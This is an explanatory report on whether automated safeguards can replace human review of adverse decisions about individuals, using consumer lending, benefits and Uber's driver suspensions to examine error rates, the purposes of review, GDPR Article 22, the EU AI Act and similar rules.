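# Human review and automated safeguards in AI decisions about individuals

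## How an automated decision about a person is made

An automated decision about a person is made by software and takes effect before anyone has considered the outcome. Banks use them to approve or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, landlords to screen tenants, and public agencies to grant or stop benefits. Many of these decisions give people what they asked for. The contested ones are adverse decisions, which refuse, reduce or end something the person sought or had, or make it more expensive.

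The usual protection against a mistaken adverse decision is a human reviewer, and in some settings the law requires one. Reviewers are slow and expensive, and they also miss errors. The lenders, insurers and agencies that run automated decision systems (the operators) therefore have an interest in automated safeguards, which are checks, limits and remedies that software carries out. Whether these safeguards can protect people as well as a reviewer depends partly on where mistakes arise and who can notice them. Consumer lending is a useful example because regulators and researchers have described its stages in some detail.

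### One application, from data to appeal

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of them employees of lenders. A bank adviser told them about a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The money easily covered the ten months until his pension started. Suppose a man in this position applies for a loan online.

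The lender first collects data from the form, the bank's own record of his account, and a credit bureau, which gathers repayment records from many businesses and sells scores to lenders. Software now does part of this work. The bank TD, for instance, has an AI agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, as Crosman reported in *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026).

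Mistakes that enter at this stage carry through to the end. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's manual for examiners whose text dates from 2007, gives an example. When a card issuer fails to report a customer's credit limit, a scoring model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. The customer then appears to have borrowed close to the limit, and the score can fall. The severance case also goes wrong at this stage, because the form has a field for current income and the man has none to enter. Another banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text box for explaining such things.

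Next, software turns the data into a score that ranks applicants by risk. In a classic scorecard, each answer earns points, for example for years with the same employer or a clean payment record, and the sum is the score. Developers set the points by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who did not. The score only ranks people until a further step, calibration, attaches a probability to it, such as one default for every 20 borrowers at a given score.

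The lender then makes a business decision about the threshold, or cut-off, score below which it will not lend. If the lender gains G on a loan that is repaid and loses L on one that defaults, a loan to someone with default probability p is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average, which is positive only when p is below G / (G + L). With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of 9,000, the break-even default probability is 10%. Real lenders also count marketing and service costs, and they move the cut-off when they want to grow or reduce their losses.

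The score and the threshold together determine the outcome, which the German process shows as a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, red means they should reject it, and yellow sends the file to a risk analyst. The applicant with no income gets red. An employee in a branch might overrule the light, but for an online application the light may be the final decision.

The person then receives a notice of the outcome, usually with some reason for it. American mortgage lenders report their reasons under nine standard codes, which include employment history, credit history and a catch-all "other". The choice of code matters because applicants can contest only what they know about. If a fact about an applicant's employment is missing, the code "employment history" would at least direct them to it, but "other" would not.

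If the applicant objects and the lender allows an appeal, the lender reopens the file. In a human appeal, a person reconsiders the decision at the applicant's request. This can help the applicant only if the reviewer considers information the form left out, because the same data run through the same scorecard will produce the same result.

### Fixed rules, scores and language models

The software at the centre of this chain may apply a fixed rule, compute a statistical score or pass the file to a language model, and the legal position often depends on which of these it does.

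A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down. In 2012 the US lending platform LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a study of that year's records, identified 180,903 applications below that score, 46% of the total, none of which led to a loan. Anyone who knows the facts of a case can work out what a fixed rule will do with it, but the rule allows only the exceptions its writer thought of.

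With a statistical score, the weights come from past data, and nobody has to choose them. A score can have many inputs. The Spanish micro-loan records in Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), *Fighting Sampling Bias*, have 2,409 features per application. The operator can still list the inputs, delete one, and test the score against old cases. In practice, scores and rules are mixed, since a cut-off is a fixed rule applied to a score. People who work with these systems do not always know whether they have a statistical score or a set of fixed rules. Züger and colleagues noticed that front-line bank staff spoke of "AI" where managers described simple rule-based programs.

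A language model takes the file as text, together with instructions in ordinary language, and generates a decision and often the reasons for it. The operator cannot look up how the model weighs one fact against another. The model can take in facts for which no field exists, such as a severance payment mentioned in a letter, but facts that ought to be irrelevant can also affect its answer.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested this with 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They gave each application to four language models twice, changing only two facts about the neighbourhood: its income relative to the metropolitan area and its minority share. Three of the four models refused the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7%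 of applications in one version and 34.0% in the other. Instructions against bias, including an explicit order to disregard the neighbourhood, did not consistently narrow the gaps. These were small open models, far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the size of the gaps may not carry over. Even with stronger models, though, telling the model to ignore a variable probably gives less control than deleting it from a scorecard, which is certain to remove its direct effect.

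Some systems combine written rules with a language model's judgment. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype for company loans at the Austrian bank Erste. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, turned a 50-page lending policy into 36 written rules that experts could inspect and correct, then compared each loan file with each rule. It correctly marked 11 of the 13 known policy exceptions in 11 files. It missed one because it could not determine whether some conditions at the end of a file belonged to the new loan or an old one. The rules were fixed, but applying them still took judgment, so calling the whole system rule-based would be misleading. Banks' internal rules may not yet reflect such distinctions. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, reports that banks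 now use AI to rate companies that want to borrow and to draft loan memos, while their internal rules have often stayed the same.

### Where a person can stand

A person can review the system's proposed outcome before it takes effect, which is called prior review. If the reviewer changes the outcome, the change is called an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, considers prior review the most consequential stage for human involvement because harm can still be avoided (EDPS, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

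Prior review can cover every proposed refusal or only the doubtful ones, as with the German yellow light. Reviewing only the doubtful ones takes much less work, but it can miss errors in the data, because a case counts as doubtful only when the score is uncertain given that data. The man with the severance payment has a zero where his income should be, so his light is red and no analyst opens the file. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to a human, since many have no mechanism for recognising them.

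Someone can instead monitor the system as a whole, by testing it before launch, auditing its error rates or rechecking a sample of finished decisions. Some faults are visible only at this level. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) covers 24.4 million US mortgage decisions in six states between 2019 and 2023. Two systems, run by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled between 78% and 90% of the automated assessments each year, and more than a thousand lenders used each system in 2021. A flaw in either would affect all those lenders at once, but a loan officer at any one of them might see only a few odd refusals and not suspect a wider problem. Sampling finds errors late, when the harm may already be done, and it provides no remedy for applicants whose files are not in the sample.

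The remaining option is for a human to review a decision only after someone complains. This uses reviewers' time efficiently because they look at files that someone has reason to think are wrong. But people appeal only if they learn of the decision, understand the reason for it and are persistent enough to object. German banks combine these arrangements to some extent. Analysts take the yellow cases, and internal auditors and financial supervisors periodically inspect the process.

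### Two kinds of error

A wrongful refusal occurs when an applicant is turned down despite qualifying under the operator's own lawful criteria. A wrongful approval is a loan to someone who did not qualify. The lender pays for most wrongful approvals, although a borrower who cannot keep up the payments suffers as well. The harm from a wrongful refusal falls almost entirely on the applicant, who goes without or borrows elsewhere on worse terms, while the lender loses only the profit on one loan.

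So the lender has a reason to care more about wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals, and Kozodoi and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their measures of score quality. In the break-even example above, one default costs as much as nine good loans bring in. A lender that tunes its system for its own profit will tolerate many mistaken refusals to avoid one bad loan.

A lender learns much less about its wrongful refusals than about its wrongful approvals. A wrongful approval tends to show up in its books as missed payments, but when it refuses an applicant, no one finds out whether he would have repaid. Of the 390,644 LendingClub applications in *Hidden Tails*, 53,367 became loans, and the records show 8,644 defaults among them. The other 337,277 applications have no repayment outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good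 Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats it as a missing data problem, in which the lender's past choices determine which outcomes it can learn from.

There are partial solutions to this problem. Lenders commonly estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, which is known as reject inference. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses the credit reports of refused mortgage applicants to see how they fared with other debts. The most direct method is to lend to some people at random. Monedo, which made micro-loans in Spain, did so for 1,967 applications, and 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of those it had approved in the normal way. Its ordinary records had therefore made applicants look much less risky than they were. Few lenders would repeat the experiment, because so many of the loans went bad. According to the FDIC chapter, lending to likely rejects merely to improve a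 model is cost-prohibitive.

Even complete repayment data would not show which refusals were wrongful. If a lender breaks even at a 10% default rate, about nine in ten applicants refused just beyond the cut-off would have repaid, yet the lender applied its criteria correctly to all of them. To find the wrongful refusals, someone has to reopen refused files, correct any factual errors and decide again, and nothing in ordinary lending prompts this.

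### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications a year, and its system proposes to refuse 30,000 of them. Of these proposed refusals, 1,500 (5%) are wrongful. Reviewers look at all 30,000 and correct 600 (40%) of the wrongful ones. That leaves 900 people wrongly refused, a residual rate of 3% of the proposed refusals.

These are round numbers for easy arithmetic. The refusal rate is within the range of real ones, since lenders turned down 20.1% of the mortgage applications in the six-state data and LendingClub turned down 86% of its applications in 2012. The 5% and the 40% are harder to compare with real figures, because ordinary lending records contain neither.

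Software could match the 3% by making fewer mistakes in the first place, with only 900 wrongful refusals among its 30,000 proposals and nobody checking them. Alternatively, a second program could check the first one's refusals and find 600 of the 1,500 errors. It would also have to leave the 28,500 correct refusals alone, because reversing just 2% of them would create 570 wrongful approvals, nearly as many errors as it had removed. Human reviewers could also reverse correct refusals, though this example generously assumes they never do. Matching the 3% through appeals alone would be hard, because at least 40% of the wrongly refused applicants would have to appeal, and if exactly 40% did, all of them would have to win.

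The 3% figure may not capture everything a reviewer does. It is the same whether the 900 errors are scattered across all applicants or fall mostly on people with unusual incomes. One banker told Züger and colleagues about a home loan for parents on parental leave. The system could not accommodate the loan, but it went through because an employee found the case reasonable and did everything by hand. In the same interviews, they also heard about credit staff who turned down a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in that line of business. Both decisions affected the error count, but the employee who handled the parents' loan also listened to an explanation that the form had no room for, and could have told them why it was approved. A program that reduced the errors to 900 might do neither.

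## What human review is meant to protect

The bank employee who pushed through the home loan for parents on leave changed the outcome, listened to an explanation and could have given one in return. An automated replacement might do only one of these things. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers who require a human reviewer rarely specify what the reviewer is for, so no one can assess whether the requirement works. They list nine possible roles. Some have little to do with the person affected, such as preserving jobs or proving that somebody did something. Five functions matter most to a person facing a refusal: catching errors, hearing facts the system lacked, using discretion in unusual cases, giving reasons, and being answerable for the result.

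### What a reviewer does for the individual

Error-catching is the easiest function to measure. Assessors can decide a sample of cases afresh without seeing the first outcome (re-adjudication), and the operator can then count the mistakes that reviewers removed and the ones they added. Whether software can also catch mistakes depends on where they lie. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, describes a woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the streets. Under US federal law, a person staying briefly with someone else can still count as homeless, and homeless people can get more in food stamps. The state's benefits software nevertheless classes her as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts the result. The caseworker may have entered the stay wrongly, or the programmers, who altered more than 900 rules when they coded the system,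 may have written this rule wrongly. A reviewer with her file could not tell which, because the software kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A program that logged every step and compared the coded rules with the law would probably find such a fault sooner than a person reading one file at a time.

Other errors occur because only the applicant knows a relevant fact. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into it. An operator can test whether a decision process takes account of such facts by adding a decisive fact to a sample of files and counting how often the outcome changes. A scorecard with no field for the fact will fail. A language model may pass,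 but the operator also has to check how often it accepts false claims. Huq argues that new facts are often irrelevant because many laws fix in advance the few facts that count. This is persuasive for someone who pleads hardship under a strict income limit, but not for someone like Taylor, whose record was wrong on a point that did count.

Discretion is needed when the rules, correctly applied, still give a result that seems wrong for the case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the value at stake individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can serve it. A credit score by definition cannot, because it generalises from past borrowers. Language models are a harder case, because one might well propose an exception for the man with the severance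 payment. People who agree with Binns would still deny that the proposal was a judgment, however low the model's error rate.

It is also hard to measure whether reviewers use discretion well, because reasonable reviewers disagree, but an operator can at least measure how much they disagree. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. Huq reports that differences between judges then grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places. Binns recognises that discretion can conflict with consistency, and adds that some people may receive human judgment while others do not. The German traffic-light system, for example, sends only the yellow cases to an analyst. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes the same conflict between discretion and consistency in public agencies, whose staff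 are supposed to treat everyone alike and also respond to each person's circumstances.

Human review is also meant to give people reasons for decisions, which automated systems have often done badly. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices in six months about its Medicaid, the public health cover for Americans on low incomes. Citron argues that poor notices discourage people from asking for a hearing and make the hearing less useful if they get one. Better software could fix much of this. An operator can also test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing the fact it cites and checking whether the decision changes.

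It is less clear whether a text that no one thought through counts as a reason. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada to have software analyse unemployment benefit cases and recommend rulings, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, but five minutes is probably too short to do more than check that the draft looks plausible.

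Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome by explaining it to a court or a superior, putting it right and bearing the consequences. Outsiders can check whether a named person has these duties and the power to carry them out. Software can keep the necessary records, but no one can discipline or sue a program. Having a human reviewer does not always make the right people accountable, however. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The ship's new steering controls had a display so small that the crew did not notice which station was in control. The navy charged the captain with homicide, while no one who had developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences. Green sees a similar risk in government, where agencies and vendors can shift the blame for a faulty algorithm onto junior staff. Making the organization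 that runs a system pay for its errors may protect people better than having a reviewer approve its decisions.

### Weighing the cost of review

American courts have a standard test for how much procedure a government decision requires. It comes from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. Judge Richard Posner, whom Citron cites, reads the test as minimising the combined cost of wrong decisions and procedure.

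On this reading, review is worth its cost when e × c × H is greater than K, where e is the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that review corrects, H is the harm done by a wrong decision, and K is the cost of a review. This leaves out any mistakes that reviewers add.

For the invented lender in the previous section, e is 5% and c is 40%, so review is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrongful refusal is more than 50 times the cost of a review. If a review costs $20, the harm must exceed $1,000. An applicant who can borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher rate may lose less than that, and one who misses the chance to buy a home may lose much more, so the result of the test varies between loans. The test does not bind private lenders, because the constitutional guarantee of due process applies to government, but it is still a useful way to organise the question.

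Prior review is easier to justify when a decision would stop a benefit. The error rate and the cost of review may be the same, but a person who needs the payment for rent and food could easily lose more than $1,000, and a back payment months later would not undo an eviction. In Medicaid cases, US courts have required a hearing before the benefit ends, at which recipients can present evidence and question witnesses. The agency has to pay for the hearing and, until the case is decided, continue benefits for some people who turn out not to qualify.

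Citron objects that courts applying the test miscount costs and benefits when software makes the decisions. A hearing costs about the same every time, so a court that grants one person a hearing has to consider the cost of granting it to everyone. Hiring an expert to find a fault in a program is expensive, but once programmers fix the fault, all later cases benefit at almost no extra cost. If the examination costs $60,000 and uncovers a fault behind 300 wrongful refusals a year, each doing $1,000 of harm, the expense far exceeds one applicant's loss, but fixing the fault prevents $300,000 of harm a year. Citron therefore wants courts to count every case the software will decide. The same reasoning favours testing the system over paying people to read files, at least for faults that repeat. It is much weaker for a one-off error like the one in Taylor's record.

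These calculations treat procedure purely as a way to get outcomes right. In a 1976 article that Huq quotes, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Supreme Court for seeing greater accuracy as the only purpose of procedural protections.

### Accuracy or respect

If human review is meant only to make decisions accurate, a sufficiently accurate automated safeguard can replace the reviewer. But a low error rate is not enough to justify that replacement if people are owed review as a form of respect, or so that someone is accountable to them. Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision without saying which purpose it should serve. *The right to human decision*, a conference paper, lists the European Union, the United States, China and the African Union as supporters of this right and distinguishes three versions of it: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer,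 a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a ban on machines making certain kinds of decision. Accuracy could justify the right to contest, but it would be an odd basis for a ban, which would apply even where the machine made fewer mistakes.

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, mainly because reviewers may add more errors than they remove. Huq expects the decision to appeal to depend more on wealth, knowledge and social class than on the strength of the case. Suppose that 20% of the invented lender's 1,500 wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 5% of the 28,500 correctly refused ones. The reviewer receives 300 good appeals and 1,425 bad ones. If the reviewer judges 80% of each group correctly, 240 people get loans they qualified for and 285 get loans they did not qualify for, so the total number of errors rises.

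The two kinds of error affect different people. The 240 are individuals who would otherwise have gone without a loan, while the lender bears most of the cost of the 285. Someone concerned with protecting applicants could reasonably accept that trade. It is harder to accept for benefits because, as Huq points out, money paid to someone who does not qualify could have gone to someone in need.

Huq also doubts that dignity is a reason to prefer human decisions. Courts and philosophers use the word in many senses, and a welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to be judged by a powerful stranger than to deal with a machine. On this view, the wish for a human may be little more than a taste that the next generation might not share. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", free of flawed training data and backed by audits. The Regulatory Review's *A Right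 to a Better Decision* endorses this approach. But Huq also considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, and exceptions for unusual cases often have one, so the proposal still leaves room for human discretion.

The case for keeping a human involved does not depend on humans being accurate. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that comparing flawed humans with better machines leaves out the moral and emotional considerations involved in decisions about people. On the legal site Jotwell, a review of a law journal article argues more specifically that, in a democracy, anyone who applies the law to others should also be subject to it, a condition no improvement in software can meet. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) adds that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if a calculation shows they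 would be better off.

This last position can mean accepting more errors. Suppose an automated safeguard would leave 600 of the invented lender's applicants wrongly refused, where human review leaves 900. Anyone who insists on the human reviewer then has to justify wrongly refusing 300 more people for the sake of respect. The best answer is probably to use the safeguard to catch errors and keep a person available to those who object. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for something similar, an individual right to contest in addition to regulation of the whole system. They model it on due process and extend it to decisions such as loans. The right can consist of precise rules or broad standards, and it can guarantee only a procedure or also certain outcomes. *Binary Governance*, an earlier article by Kaminski, supports combining individual rights with system-wide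 regulation on the grounds that only individual rights can fully meet concerns about dignity and justification. Huq's point about bad appeals still applies, but as a concern about the design and cost of appeals rather than a reason to leave people without them.

Experiments can test whether people view the same decision differently when an algorithm makes it instead of a person. In a 2018 experiment by Lee, which Green cites, participants read about decisions at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two about equally fair for tasks such as scheduling, but rated the algorithm as less fair for hiring and for evaluating staff. Applicants might view a refused loan either way, depending on whether they see it as a calculation or as a judgement of their character. Huq mentions research linking the chance to be heard by an official with greater compliance with the law afterwards,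 though other researchers have challenged it. Attitudes may have changed since 2018, now that more than a billion people use AI. Even a stable preference for human decisions would not prove that people are entitled to them, since people can be content with a procedure that treats them badly.

Equivalent protection means protection of the individual that is no worse, by a stated measure and margin, than the human review it replaces. An operator that claims this for its automated safeguards should address each function separately:

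- Errors: how many wrongful refusals remain, how many correct refusals the safeguards reverse, and whether anyone checks for faults that repeat across files.
- Missing facts: whether people can submit information the system lacked, and how often a true and relevant fact changes the outcome.
- Unusual cases: who or what may depart from the rules, which applicants get that consideration, and how consistently they get it.
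- Reasons: whether the stated reason is the one that determined the outcome, and whether the person can use it to object.
- Answerability: which person or body has to explain and correct the decision, and what happens to them if they do not.

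## Decisions that a human must review

Laws on human review focus on when a person must take part. They usually require it when three conditions are met, namely that there is a decision about an individual, a machine makes it alone or nearly alone, and it has a serious effect. An operator that can show one condition is not met does not need a reviewer, so most disputes are about what satisfies each condition.

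### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Although the text describes a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an operator can break the rule even if nobody objects. The UK, Colorado and California's privacy rules allow more automation, with other safeguards.

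Article 22 applies to any type of software, whether a fixed rule, such as LendingClub's minimum credit score of 660, or a language model. It also covers favorable decisions, since approving a loan has legal effects too. The requirement that the decision be based "solely" on automated processing matters more in practice. Article 22 does not apply if a person considers the case and makes the decision, but regulators say it still applies if the person merely passes on the machine's result.

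Operators may still let a machine decide alone in three situations, one of which is when this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person. In guidelines from 2018, EU privacy regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so an operator cannot rely on this exception if a less intrusive method would work. They also accept that volume can make human involvement impractical, and give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. An online lender with 100,000 applications a year could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker if the lender already employs credit analysts.

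EU or national law can also authorise automated decisions, provided it includes suitable safeguards. German law, for example, lets insurers decide a claim automatically when they grant what the customer asked for. The remaining exception is explicit consent, which people must give freely. An applicant who cannot get a loan any other way has probably not consented freely. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the operator needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

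An operator that relies on contract or consent must provide the safeguards in Article 22(3). At a minimum, people must be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A person intervenes only on request, after the decision has been made. So for much online lending, Article 22 probably results in human review on appeal rather than before the decision.

If the invented lender reviews all 30,000 proposed refusals at $20 each, it spends $600,000 and corrects 600 of the 1,500 wrongful ones. If it waits for appeals instead, and people appeal at the rates assumed earlier, it reviews 1,725 files for $34,500 and corrects 240. That leaves 1,260 people wrongly refused instead of 900. An appeal may well cost more than $20, because someone has to hear the applicant, but the two arrangements would cost the same only if each appeal cost about $350.

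Appeals may also be rarer than this. The trade site PPC Land reports that, in a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which operators may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposed text lets an operator fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. This would remove the main argument against using the contract exception, and people would depend more on being able to object afterwards.

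### When a score counts as the decision

When a lender relies on a credit bureau's score, it is less clear who makes the decision. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

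In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument (case C-634/21). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to give OQ information that only SCHUFA had, and SCHUFA would have no duty to provide it.

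After this judgment, how far the score determines a refusal matters more than who signs it. The Court did not define "strongly". In the German traffic-light system, a red light that nearly always ends in refusal would probably meet that standard, even if an employee sends the letter. A yellow light probably would not if the analyst reads the file and often departs from the score. A lender could count how often its staff depart from the score, but a low rate would not prove that they rely on it strongly, because careful staff will usually agree with a reliable score.

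The judgment did not ban credit scoring, since the exceptions in Article 22 remain available. But it made the article easier to use against scores, and regulators and courts have since done so. PPC Land reports that an Austrian ruling in September 2025 found certain automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA two months later to explain individual scores. It also lists a Berlin judgment in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right to human intervention.

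### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. Sterling (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes it as the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. The largest, €1.2 billion against Meta, concerned data transfers, so Uber's is the largest GDPR fine over automated decisions.

The case began when a human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Drivers with low ratings also lost access to their accounts, sometimes permanently.

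The authority found that these were automated decisions because no human took part in them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French privacy regulator, which cooperated on the case, explains that they significantly affected drivers because those with blocked accounts cannot take rides and earn money. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made the decisions. Reuters and PPC Land place the conduct between 2018 and 2022, while The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* gives 2020 to 2022.

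Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That suggests it once did, though the evidence is weak because the newspaper was paraphrasing. There is better evidence that Uber's human review has sometimes been minimal. In 2023, in a case brought by other drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some of Uber's fraud deactivations was little more than symbolic.

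Uber also calls the fine disproportionate and points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and drivers whom the software suspended temporarily. In any case, the authority based the fine on turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's €44.5 billion in worldwide revenue for 2025, and the maximum is 4%. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed. It also cites an analysis that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge, so Uber's final fine could be much lower.

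Even if Uber wins the argument about permanent deactivations, the temporary ones are still at issue, and Uber does not appear to deny that software alone imposed them. The temporary ones probably matter more for other operators, because if losing a few days of work is a significant effect, then presumably so is having a benefit payment frozen by an agency's software during a fraud check.

It is less clear whether a human had to review the decisions beforehand or only on appeal. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at them first, but under the contract exception a human appeal could have been enough. When The Next Web covered the case, neither side had published the authority's full decision, so outsiders could not see why it thought no exception applied.

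### Oversight under the EU AI Act

An organization can comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024 without having anyone review individual decisions. Most of the Act's duties apply to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, determine eligibility for public benefits, or hire and manage workers. The list does not include tenant screening by private landlords or the pricing of car insurance. Software that only executes rules written by people is not AI under the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it.

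Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article does not specify how often they must do any of these things. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a regulator could argue that some uses require a person to check individual cases. But a lender could argue that it is enough for a trained employee to monitor refusal rates and sample files.

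A special rule in the same article gives the lender's reading some support. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators therefore knew how to require a check of every case, but did not require one for credit, insurance or benefits.

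Article 26 requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to follow the developer's instructions. Operators must also monitor the system's performance, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that they are subject to it.

Article 86 is the most directly useful provision for someone who has been refused. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it also applies when a person made the decision with the system's help.

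An employee monitoring the lender's system would see nothing unusual in the case of the man with the severance payment, since applicants with no income normally get a red light. An explanation under Article 86 should include the fact that the system recorded his income as zero, which he needs to know to point out the mistake. But the article does not oblige anyone to reconsider his case. For that, he would have to rely on Article 22(3) of the GDPR or the lender's goodwill.

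The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26, which were due to apply from that August. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before the end of 2027.

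### Canada's tiers and California's bill on dismissals

Article 22 has a single threshold for how serious a decision must be. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments but not private companies, has four levels. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that scores the system's likely impact as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system at level I, where effects are slight, brief and easy to reverse. Level II runs up to 50% and level III up to 75%. Higher scores fall in level IV, where effects may be irreversible.

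At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, the department must specify where in the process people intervene, and a human must make the final decision. At every level, departments must tell people how to challenge a decision.

The questionnaire also gives points for safeguards, such as consulting experts and checking data quality. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the impact score falls by 15%. This would lower a score of 55% to about 47% and move the system from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Canada therefore already allows other safeguards to replace a reviewer for systems near the boundary. But a department earns the points by having the safeguards in place, and nobody has to show that they prevent as many wrongful refusals as a reviewer would.

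California legislators have tried to require human review of decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. As introduced in 2026, SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions and would require a person to look for independent evidence before acting on the system's output. The governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The bills address decisions like Uber's deactivation of drivers with low ratings, but a law would cover drivers only if it treats them as workers.

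### The model providers' terms

A contract may still require a lender in a country without such laws to employ reviewers. Companies that supply AI models (model providers) set terms for all their users, and several now restrict automated decisions about people. These terms do not affect a lender that uses only its own scorecard. A refused applicant is not a party to the contract and probably cannot enforce it, but the provider can cut off a lender that breaks it.

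The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 has the most detailed requirements. They apply to what Anthropic calls high-risk AI recommendations, in 11 areas that include credit, insurance, housing, employment, healthcare access and public benefits. Before an operator uses such a recommendation to implement a decision, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. A qualified reviewer has enough training or experience in the field to judge the model's output, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the operator must tell the individual that AI was involved.

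In credit, the requirement covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and reducing or closing an existing one. It also covers producing a credit score for such decisions, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by calling the output only a score, much as in the SCHUFA case.

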